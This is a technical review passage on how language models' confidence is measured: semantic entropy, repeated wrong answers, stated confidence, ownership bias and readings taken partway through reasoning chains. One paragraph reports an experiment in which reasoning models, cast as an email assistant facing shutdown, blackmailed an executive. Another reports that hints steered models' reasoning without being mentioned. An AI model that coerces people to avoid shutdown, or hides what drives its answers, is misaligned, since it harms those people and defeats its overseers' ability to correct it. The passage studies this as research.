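
The share of the largest group ignores how the remaining answers are distributed. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, uses all the groups:

SE(x) = −Σₖ π(k) ln π(k)

It is zero when every answer has the same meaning and rises as the probability spreads over more meanings. Their example asks for the capital of France. In both rows the three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1:

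| Answers | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, Rome, London | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Paris, It's Paris, London | 0.94 | 0.33 |

In the second row, grouping gives Paris 0.9 and London 0.1, so the entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33. When a provider hides the token probabilities, the shares nₖ/N can replace π(k). Farquhar and colleagues found that this discrete version performed about as well.

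Semantic entropy can distinguish cases that have the same sampled confidence. If 14 of 20 samples give the same answer and the other six all give a second answer, the entropy is 0.61. If the other six give six different answers, it is 1.15. Entropy is not a probability of being correct, so researchers usually evaluate it by AUROC.

In the 2023 experiments, a 30-billion-parameter model gave ten answers to each trivia question. The ten answers had an average of 1.9 different meanings when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy predicted which answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.83. Farquhar and colleagues then tested six chat models on five sets of questions. The average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy over wordings.

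They also adapted the method to biographies written by GPT-4. Comparing whole biographies would not work, since one version might cover a person's family and the next their career. Instead, they split each biography into separate claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, sampled new answers to those questions, and measured how much the answers varied. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

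In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found that the discrete version makes models look too certain, because ten samples often miss some of the meanings a model could produce. They borrow a correction from ecology, where the same problem arises in counting species from a limited sample. If n samples contain k meanings, f₁ of which appear only once, the estimated total is kn/(n − f₁). For example, if ten samples contain four meanings, two of which appear only once, the estimate is 4 × 10/(10 − 2) = 5 meanings.

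The paper combined this estimate with a second one and used the result to adjust the entropy. For all five models and all four question sets, the adjusted entropy from ten samples was closer than the standard estimate to a reference value based on 100 samples. At detecting wrong answers, two estimates of the number of meanings ranked above all but one of the other text-only methods. Much of the useful information therefore seems to lie in how many different meanings a model's answers have, and less in exactly how often each meaning occurs.

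### The same wrong answer every time

Agreement between samples is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses, because every sample comes from the same model and prompt. If the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.9, more samples only give a more precise estimate of that 0.9.

Farquhar and colleagues aimed to use semantic entropy to detect only arbitrary errors, as when a model sometimes gives the right target for the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar wrong one. They expected the method to fail on errors learned from false training data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and reported an AUROC of 0.58.

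Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and all 15 samples at T = 0.5 have the same meaning as that answer. They measured how well several readouts distinguished these errors from correct answers. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on science questions.

| AUROC | Errors repeated in every sample | Errors that varied |
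|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 |

The low value for semantic entropy is largely due to how the errors were selected, since 15 matching answers have an entropy of zero. Across four models and two sets of questions, the AUROC of P(True) on repeated errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.75, so asking a model to judge its answer sometimes helped detect errors that sampling missed.

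Across nine Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as model size increased, while self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the mistakes in larger models. A second model can help find them. Of the questions on which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made a self-consistent error, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6%.

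High agreement can also occur with low accuracy on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family on competition maths and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Each measurement used 50 samples at a temperature of 1. Agreement correlated positively with correctness for every model and prompt type, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

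In 77% of the measurements on GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had lower agreement but slightly higher accuracy. The data came from 53 participants in a graduate course, who wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions and again found that GPT-4.1 had higher agreement but no higher accuracy. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that high-agreement answers from models in the same family were correct between 42% and 83% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark.

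Stronger models make fewer errors for voting to correct. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered 1,037 questions from law school admission tests five times each. Voting raised its accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%. The paper calls this gain negligible, although voting corrected 18 of about 28 wrong first answers. On the questions it still got wrong, GPT-5 typically chose the same wrong option all five times.

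Reasoning may make repeated errors more likely. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. The rate was higher with reasoning on for both models on all five benchmarks.

### Variation between prompts

Repeated samples from one prompt do not show how much the answer depends on that prompt's wording. Suppose a researcher asks for the capital of France in ten ways. One model answers "Paris" with probability 0.7 for every wording. Another always answers "Paris" for seven of the wordings and "Rome" for the other three. Pooling the answers hides this difference, because the expected share for Paris is 0.7 in both cases.

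The law of total variance separates the two sources. If pⱼ is the probability of "Paris" for wording j, and each wording supplies the same number of samples, then

total variance = average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + variance of pⱼ

The total is 0.21 for both models. All of it comes from sampling in the first model and from the wording in the second. A researcher who takes only one sample per wording can't tell the two models apart.

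Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, test the two kinds of variation separately. To measure robustness, they reword the prompt and compare a readout's confidence in answers with the same meaning. To measure stability and sensitivity, they keep the prompt fixed and compare the readout's confidence in different sampled answers. Across 11 models, most of the ten readouts were robust to rewording but gave similar confidence to answers with different meanings. They left out sampling-based readouts, which already combine several responses into one score.

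Repeated samples of a multiple-choice prompt also repeat any preference the model has for an option's letter or position. Ding found that part of the agreement on GPQA depended on the order of the options. In Althoubi's summary of that test, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29 when the options were reordered. Shuffling the options between samples would expose this bias, but the share of samples that agree on an answer would then be an average over several prompts.

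### Cost and access

When a model's token probabilities are visible, one run on a multiple-choice question gives its exact confidence in each letter for that prompt. Estimating a confidence of 0.70 to within 0.05 by sampling takes about 320 answers. Token probabilities can also show a drop from 0.99 to 0.97, which a few dozen samples would probably miss.

Sampling has an advantage over sequence probability on open-ended questions because it covers every wording the model is likely to use, rather than only one. It takes more compute as the number and length of the answers increase. Grouping 20 answers can require up to 190 pairwise comparisons, but usually takes far fewer because each new answer only needs to be compared with one member of each group. Kuhn and colleagues found that these comparisons took little compute relative to generating the answers.

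Wang and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten samples, which provide most of the accuracy gain from voting. Measuring confidence takes more samples. With five, an answer's share can only be a multiple of 0.2, and the margin of error around 0.70 is about ±0.40.

The extra samples may also not always produce a better signal. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found that agreement correlated with correctness at 0.31 in GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, the difference could easily be due to chance.

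## Confidence stated by the model

Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model writes when asked how sure it is. Getting it doesn't require token probabilities or repeated samples, so the method works with any chat model and adds only a few tokens to the reply. But the number is generated text, and it depends on how the request is worded and on which numbers the model tends to write.

### Ways of asking

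Researchers can ask for the model's confidence in the same prompt as the question. Many studies use a prompt from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian and colleagues, 2023) that tells the model to give its best guess and the probability, between 0 and 1, that the guess is right. The model writes the guess on one line and the probability on the next. A variant from the same paper calls for several guesses, each with its own probability.

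The researcher can also get a stated confidence afterwards, by showing the model a question with an answer and asking how likely that answer is to be correct. This works for any answer, including one the model would not have given.

A third format replaces numbers with words. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a choice of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). They converted each phrase to the midpoint of its range, so "Highly likely" (0.8–0.9) counted as 0.85. They also tried two numerical scales on questions from the same trivia collection:

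| Scale given to Gemma 3 27B | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ten phrases | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 9, in a much shorter prompt | 0.17 | 0.68 |

The choice of scale made little difference here, but the timing of the request may matter more. Gemma rated its answers once as it gave them and again when shown the same questions and answers in a new prompt. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63, so each accounted for only about 40% of the variance in the other.

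### Clustering on a few numbers

Models use very little of the scale when they state their confidence as a number. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label 872 film reviews as positive or negative and give its confidence from 0 to 100. The model used only eight different numbers, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95.

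Across four classification tasks, the five most common values made up an average of 92% of Qwen's ratings and 96% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. With reasoning turned on, the figures were still 89% and 90%. A scale from 0 to 9 made the clustering worse, and most of Qwen's ratings on the film reviews were 8 or 9.

When a model gives many answers the same confidence rating, a user can't set a cut-off as precisely. On the film reviews, discarding the least confident 23.6% of Qwen's labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next available cut-off discarded 39.7% and left the rest 98.7% accurate. A small shift in belief may also go undetected, because the model may write 95 both before and after it.

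Ties can also distort comparisons between readouts. An accuracy-rejection curve shows how accurate the remaining answers are as a user discards the least confident ones, and the area under it summarises the readout's usefulness for this purpose. Much published code joins the points on the curve with straight lines, which gives a readout credit for cut-offs that it cannot provide. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared this with a stepped curve, which counts only the cut-offs that exist:

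| Qwen3-32B, average area over four tasks | Straight lines | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Token confidence in the label | 0.723 | 0.723 |

Stated confidence looks better than token confidence with straight lines, but slightly worse with steps. Switching from straight lines to steps also moves agreement among four samples from first place to last, because it has so few possible values.

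### Averaging over the digits

When a model writes "95", it has chosen each digit from a probability distribution. Merdjanovska and colleagues recover some of the discarded information by replacing each digit with its expected value:

C = Σ 10d × P(x₁ = d) + Σ d × P(x₂ = d), with d running from 0 to 9

Here x₁ is the tens digit and x₂ the units digit. Suppose the model writes 95 after giving the tens digit a probability of 0.7 for 9, 0.2 for 8 and 0.1 for 7. The expected value of the tens is 10 × (6.3 + 1.6 + 0.7) = 86. If the units digit is then 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, its expected value is 4, and the total is 90. If the model writes 95 on another question with the same units probabilities, but with a probability of 0.98 for a tens digit of 9 and 0.02 for 8, the total is 93.8, almost four points higher.

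The formula is an approximation, because the probabilities for the units digit come from a run in which the model has already written 9. An exact calculation would need another run for each possible tens digit. In the first example, the model had only a 0.3 chance of starting with another digit, so the approximation changes the result by at most 1.5 points. The formula also treats every number as having two digits, so it would count a "1" that begins "100" as 10.

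The table compares this method with alternatives on the same four tasks. Cost is relative to asking for the label alone.

| Qwen3-32B | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence in the label | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Expected value over the digits | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7 |
| Average stated confidence over four samples | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
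| Two guesses, each with a confidence | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |

Averaging over the digits mainly improves resolution. On each task, Qwen wrote at most 12 different numbers, while there were at least 630 different expected values. To reach 98% accuracy on the film reviews, a user would have to discard 28.1% of the labels using the expected values, compared with 39.7% using the written numbers. But the ECE hardly changed, so averaging separates tied answers without correcting the model's overconfidence. Asking for two guesses improved both AUROC and ECE more, and it needs no token probabilities.

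### Why early comparisons disagreed

Three early papers reached different conclusions about stated confidence. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, showed that a model could be trained to state probabilities that tracked its accuracy. Tian and colleagues then found that chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than confidence estimated from sampled answers. Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that stated confidence was often too high and worked less well than agreement among samples.

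The papers compared stated confidence with different measures. Lin and colleagues used the log-probability of the answer and the log-probability of "True" after it. Tian and colleagues could not see token probabilities, so they used how often an answer appeared in ten samples, from a prompt that did not ask for confidence. Xiong and colleagues measured agreement among five samples, from a prompt that asked for confidence. The papers also used different models and questions, so their results do not directly contradict one another.

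*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) reviewed twelve such studies, which used fifteen methods. The studies specified the prompt behind the token or sampled measure for eleven of the methods. Five of those prompts asked for confidence and six did not. The review was not a systematic survey, but it raised the question of how much it matters whether the prompt asks for confidence.

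### One answer under different prompts

To find out, Kim and Kang kept the answers fixed and changed only the text before them. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. Each model answered questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four subjects of MMLU without seeing any answer options. This gave 20 combinations of model and dataset, each with 734 to 1,155 questions.

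Each model responded once to Tian and colleagues' prompt, giving an answer and a stated confidence. The researchers marked the answer right or wrong by comparing it with the accepted answers. They then fed the same answer back to the model after different texts and measured its length-normalised likelihood each time, keeping the stated confidence and the correctness label fixed.

| Text before the answer | Mean token confidence | ECE | AUROC |
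|---|---|---|---|
| Question and "Answer:" in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Question in the user's message, "Answer:" at the start of the reply | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Confidence prompt in the user's message, "Guess:" at the start of the reply | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence, for comparison | | 0.433 | 0.702 |

After the bare question, token confidence was much worse than stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones. After the confidence prompt, its AUROC was higher in all 20 combinations. A change of scale alone could not have caused this improvement, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

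The average ECE barely moved because large increases and decreases cancelled out. Token confidence was usually too low after the bare question and always too high after the confidence prompt. Suppose average confidence rises from 0.15 to 0.73. If 70% of the answers are correct, the gap between confidence and accuracy falls from 0.55 to 0.03. If 30% are correct, it grows from 0.15 to 0.43.

To measure these changes, Kim and Kang subtracted the ECE of token confidence from that of stated confidence in each combination. The average size of this difference was 0.304 after the bare question, and switching to the confidence prompt changed it by 0.287 on average. For AUROC, the corresponding figures were 0.145 and 0.189. Under each measure, which readout was better changed in 8 of the 20 combinations by more than sampling error could explain.

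Most of the improvement in ranking came from the instruction to give a short answer. Replacing the plain question with an instruction to write only a brief guess raised AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. Asking for a probability as well left AUROC unchanged or slightly lower, depending on the rest of the prompt. Plausibly, an assistant given a bare question may tend to begin with a full sentence, so the probability of a short answer partly reflects the format of the reply. The experiment did not isolate this cause.

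The confidence prompt also gives higher token confidence to answers generated under it. The researchers collected a second answer to each question by instructing the model to write only a brief guess. The two answers had nearly equal token confidence after the bare question, but after the confidence prompt, the answer generated under that prompt scored 0.187 higher on average. When the researchers repeated the main test on the second set of answers, AUROC was 0.775 under the brief-guess prompt that had generated them, 0.730 under the confidence prompt and 0.573 after the bare question.

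In further tests, the effect was at least as large in four bigger models, including Qwen2.5-72B. In base models it was about half as large when measured by ECE, and AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations. When the models saw lettered options and replied with a letter, the choice of prompt made little difference for four of the five models, though even the simpler prompt in that test asked for only a letter. The study did not cover closed models, long answers or reasoning.

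### What a comparison should report

Kim and Kang recommend reporting nine details when comparing stated and token confidence. The table shows why each one matters. "Difference" means the gap between stated and token confidence.

| What to report | Evidence from the experiments |
|---|---|
| Prompt and decoding method that produced the answer | A prompt gave its own answers 0.187 more token confidence than answers from another prompt |
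| Whether token confidence and correctness refer to the model's own answer | Scoring the reference answer instead lowered mean token confidence from 0.732 to 0.273 |
| Full prompt under which token confidence is read, and where the answer starts | Changing them moved the difference by 0.287 in ECE and 0.189 in AUROC |
| How the token probabilities are combined | Using only the first token moved the difference in ECE by about 0.06 |
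| Rule for marking answers correct, and answer format | Requiring an exact match moved the difference in ECE by 0.181 after the bare question but by 0.005 after the confidence prompt |
| A ranking measure such as AUROC as well as ECE | The prompt with the lower ECE depended on the model's accuracy |
| Method of estimating ECE, including the bins | Other methods moved the difference by at most 0.027 on average |
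| Confidence intervals for the difference | Of 13 apparent reversals in AUROC, only 8 were clear of sampling error |
| Source and exact wording of any answer supplied to the model | Rewording a correct answer changed stated confidence by 0.114 on average |

No prompt gives a neutral measure of token confidence. If a model uses token confidence to decide whether to give its own answer, Kim and Kang recommend measuring it under the prompt that produced the answer. A correction for overconfidence also has to be fitted under the prompt in use. When they fitted one such correction under one prompt and applied it under another, the Brier score was 0.12 to 0.15 worse than with a correction fitted under the second prompt.

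### Rating a supplied answer

Stated confidence might reflect how hard a question is and contain little information about the particular answer. It can still score well on standard metrics. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions whose chance of a correct answer ranged evenly from 0 to 1, with ten answers to each. They gave all ten answers to a question the same confidence, equal to that question's chance of a correct answer. This confidence had almost perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.83, even though it did not separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

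Kim and Kang tested this by placing different answers after "Guess:" and letting the model write only the probability. The answers included the reference answer, a wrong answer that another model had given, and an answer to an unrelated question. Supplying the model's original answer this way hardly changed its rating, so the procedure itself had little effect.

The reference answer received only 0.056 more confidence on average than another model's wrong answer to the same question. It received more in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%. The models did give low confidence to answers of the wrong kind, averaging 0.183 for answers taken from unrelated questions. However, the reference and wrong answer pairs came mostly from hard questions. The models had answered only 23.6% of them correctly, and a model that can't produce the right answer is unlikely to give it more confidence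 than a wrong one.

Stated confidence also depended on the wording of a correct answer. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer. The main reference form received 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative, and 0.152 more when the two strings differed. This effect was larger than the average difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. When the researchers used the first alternative as the correct answer, TriviaQA's wrong answers received 0.019 more confidence than the correct ones.

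On questions a model had answered wrongly, it assigned its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the reference answer. The prompt did not identify who had written any of the answers. The model may have this small preference simply because it finds its own answer more plausible, which is also why it gave that answer.

### Answers presented as the model's own

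Presenting an answer as the model's own has a larger effect on its confidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models the same answer either as their own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They measured confidence with P(True), a percentage and a seven-point verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". On MMLU they did this for each of the four options, so a model would not have chosen most of the answers attributed to it.

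The table shows how much more confident models were when the answer appeared as their own. The first four rows are averages over six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

| Questions | P(True) | Percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU with options | 0.158 | 0.181 | 0.268 |
| MMLU without options | 0.075 | 0.165 | 0.196 |
| GSM8K, maths problems | 0.195 | 0.101 | 0.135 |
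| TruthfulQA | 0.094 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| MMLU with options, GPT-5.2 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.222 |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. On MMLU with options, the percentage rose by 0.354 in Qwen3 30B but by only 0.015 in Llama 3.1 70B. In the same Qwen model, it rose by just 0.007 on GSM8K.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias and suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. Models commonly defer to users, which would have the opposite effect of raising confidence in the user's answers. But the two percentage prompts also differ in wording, since one asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and this may account for part of the effect.

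The bias makes the ratings inconsistent with one another. Exactly one of the four MMLU options is correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Across formats, the average total ranged from 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence. On MMLU with options, this lowered ECE by 0.098 for P(True), 0.179 for the percentage and 0.261 for the verbal scale. Part of this gain comes from the test's design. Only a quarter of the answers shown were correct, so almost any overall drop in confidence would have improved calibration. The paper reports no AUROC, so it is unclear whether the change also helps a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

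### How a model produces the number

A model might work out its confidence only when it reaches the request to state it, or it might already have evaluated the answer by then. Kumaran and colleagues looked for evidence of each possibility inside Gemma 3 27B. Each of the model's 62 layers computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token in the prompt. A token's activation can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones.

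The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and finally "Confidence:". Because the line break comes before the instructions, the activation at the line break cannot depend on them. If that activation influences the rating, the model must have begun to evaluate the answer before reaching the instructions.

The first experiment used steering, which adds a fixed direction to an activation. The direction was the average activation over 25 high-confidence cases minus the average over 25 low-confidence cases. Adding it at the line break raised Gemma's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered that confidence. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also worked, but the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break or at the colon just before the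 answer.

Next they used patching, which restores part of a damaged computation. When they replaced the tokens of each answer with averages from other answers, Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring only the line break's original activation in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's activation recovered none. The information must therefore be spread across the line break and other positions.

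The activation at the line break might have represented the answer's content instead of an evaluation of the answer. To check this, the researchers moved the activation from one question to another. Gemma's confidence fell when the activation came from a low-confidence question and rose when it came from a high-confidence one. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect.

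They traced the route by blocking connections between tokens in a short prompt with a scale from 0 to 9. Blocking the line break's access to the answer changed about 20% of the ratings, and blocking the final colon's access to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the colon's direct access to the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than a control. This suggests that most of the information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. In the longer prompt, blocking the link between the line break and the colon had no effect, possibly because the information could travel through the many tokens between them.

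Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether stated confidence just restates token confidence. They summarised each answer's token log-probabilities in six ways, including the average, the lowest value and the value for the first token. Together, these measures explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence. The layer 40 activation at the line break explained another 38%. That share may depend on how the regression was fitted, since the activation alone explained about 75% in a separate analysis.

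Kumaran and colleagues interpret the additional information as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. On these trivia questions, however, stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the answer's average log-probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Some of the additional variance could come from influences unrelated to correctness, such as the wording effect that Kim and Kang found. A separate test is needed to determine whether stated confidence predicts a model's decisions.

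The main pattern held on two other sets of questions and in Qwen 2.5 7B, but steering had a weaker effect in Qwen, and the swaps on MMLU showed only a statistically nonsignificant trend. The researchers did not test small changes in the wording of the prompts. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, patching and swaps at the line break also changed stated confidence. Replacing the line break's activation with an average disrupted Gemma's ratings but had no effect in Magistral. The end of Magistral's written reasoning carried much of the same information, which may have made up for the loss.

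## Confidence when the model reasons before it answers

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, so the probability of its answer depends on that chain. If the chain ends with "so the total is 42", a probability of 0.99 for "42" mostly shows that the model can repeat its own conclusion. The 0.99 is the model's confidence given that chain, and another chain for the same question might have reached a different total.

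Confidence given only the question is an average over all the chains the model could write:

p(a | q) = Σᵣ p(r | q) × p(a | r, q)

Suppose a question has two options, A and B. Half of the model's reasoning chains lead to A with probability 0.99, and the other half lead to B with probability 0.99. After any single chain, the probability at the answer slot is 0.99 for one of the options, but the confidence in A averaged over chains is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.50.

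Sampling many chains and counting the final answers estimates this sum, so the sum is the same quantity as sampled confidence. A researcher could instead average the slot probabilities of A over the sampled chains, but that hardly helps here because nearly all the uncertainty lies in which chain the model writes. The variance of a single sampled answer is 0.25, and the variance of the slot probability between chains is 0.49² = 0.24, so averaging the probabilities needs only about 4% fewer chains for the same precision.

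For the same reason, the probability at the answer slot may not show a shift in belief. If a sentence added to the prompt cuts the share of chains leading to A from 50% to 30%, the average confidence in A across chains falls to about 0.30, but the model still assigns a probability of 0.99 to whichever answer each chain reaches. The average may not be calibrated either, since Nakkiran and colleagues find that chain-of-thought reasoning often breaks the calibration of sampled answers.

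### Three readings partway through a chain

Researchers can follow confidence through the reasoning by stopping after the first t steps and taking one of three readings.

| Method | What the researcher does at step t | What the reading estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | Ends the reasoning and reads the probabilities at the answer slot | Confidence in each answer if the model has to stop now |
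| Resampling | Lets the model finish the chain many times and counts the final answers | Confidence in each answer if the model keeps reasoning |
| Stated confidence | Ends the reasoning and asks for an answer and a number | The confidence the model writes at that point |

Resampling before the first step estimates the sum over all chains, and resampling after the last step gives the ordinary slot reading. The 0.50 and 0.99 in the example are therefore the first and last points on the same curve.

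Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, show that this curve's average value after the next step equals its current value, so it has no predictable trend. In the example, confidence in A starts at 0.50 and moves to 0.99 in half the chains and 0.01 in the other half, which still averages 0.50. This follows from the rules of probability however badly a model reasons, so it can't be used to test for good reasoning. Forced answers don't have this constraint and can improve steadily as the model works out a solution.

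Whether to stop a model's reasoning early depends on both the chance that an answer forced now would be right and the chance that the final answer will be right if the model continues. Suppose two chains of reasoning each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer, but an answer forced now would be right 75% of the time in the first and 25% in the second. Stopping now would raise expected accuracy in the first chain and lower it in the second.

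### Resampling from a chosen point

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, applied resampling to every token of GPT-3.5's responses. They took 30 questions or prompts from each of seven tasks and generated one response to each. At every position, they considered up to ten possible next tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations after each. The distribution of outcomes at position t is

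oₜ = Σ_w p(w | earlier tokens) × oₜ,w

where oₜ,w is the distribution of final answers when token w comes next.

One question depended on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct name, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the 34th token, where the response named Mia Sara instead. From then on, almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara. Confidence rose from about 40% at the first token to about 100% at the last. In a physics question, the answer depended on one digit, and the model gave "9" a probability of 0.54 and "8" a probability of 0.29.

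A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of the responses to a letter puzzle, 43% on MMLU and 27% on GSM8K, but in none on a simple coin-flip task. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how often sampling would pick a token that greatly changes the outcomes, which with two possible answers means a shift of at least about 42 percentage points. Depending on the task, a response had on average a 13% to 33% chance of finishing without such a token.

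These figures come from one old model and small samples. Sampling already produces likely continuations more often, and the calculation then weights each one by its probability, so the outcomes may look more concentrated than they are. The method is also hard to use because it needs about a million tokens per question.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, resampled at the level of sentences, with 100 continuations from each point. Four reasoning models played an email assistant that faces a shutdown and has found compromising messages about the executive responsible. For each model, the researchers collected 20 chains that led to blackmail. They then replaced individual sentences and measured the change in outcomes with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

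importance = KL[outcomes without the sentence's content ‖ outcomes with the sentence]

A model may repeat a deleted idea a few sentences later, which would hide the idea's effect. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the chain. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them changed outcomes by only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects. A reason that appears in a chain may therefore contribute almost nothing to the decision.

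A second experiment tracked a hint's influence through the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The researchers found 40 MMLU questions on which a hint, presented as a professor's opinion, made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose a wrong option. For each question, they chose one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentence, then its first two, and so on, into a prompt with no hint, and sampled 100 completions each time.

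The share of completions that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually as more of the chain was copied. Some rise was inevitable because every chosen chain ended with that answer, but it could have been sudden. The hint seems to have biased many small choices, such as which facts to recall and when to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often introduces a reconsideration, appeared 30% less often in hinted chains.

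Resampling partway through a chain can also improve answers. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) reports that taking the most common answer among the resampled completions raised accuracy by up to 13% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

### Settling on an answer before the text does

Forced answers show that models can often give their final answer long before their written reasoning reaches it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from partial chains of reasoning: forcing the model to answer at that point, applying a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's activations), and having Gemini 2.5 Flash judge from the text alone whether the chain had reached an answer.

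On MMLU, forced answers and the probe predicted R1's final choice well from the beginning, while Gemini did so only later. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. GPT-OSS showed the same contrast between easy and hard questions, but it was weaker.

In 215 of 522 R1 chains on MMLU, the probe gave the final answer at least 90% probability throughout. These chains still contained some reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking, but fewer than half as many per step as the other chains. Stopping R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy.

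The probe learned to predict the answer a chain would end with, so in principle it estimates the same quantity as resampling. A high value could mean that the answer is already available, or only that further reasoning reliably leads to it. The forced answers help to separate these cases. They were also accurate early on MMLU, so R1 probably needed little of its written reasoning there.

A model can move suddenly from tentative guesses to a stable answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) read answer probabilities after each reasoning step in several model families. Confidence often jumped within a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and later steps left it unchanged. Ending the reasoning at that point shortened it by up to 55% with little loss of performance.

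An answer that stops changing may still be wrong. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines commitment by the model's final answer, so a model can commit to a mistake. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined the errors of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. In 33.8% of those errors, the wrong option had taken the lead by the midpoint of the reasoning and kept it at every later check.

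Intervening on activations gives stronger evidence that an early signal affects the decision. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to call an external tool. A probe could sometimes predict the choice before the model generated its first reasoning token. Steering the activations along the direction associated with the decision reversed the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often justified the new choice in the reasoning that followed.

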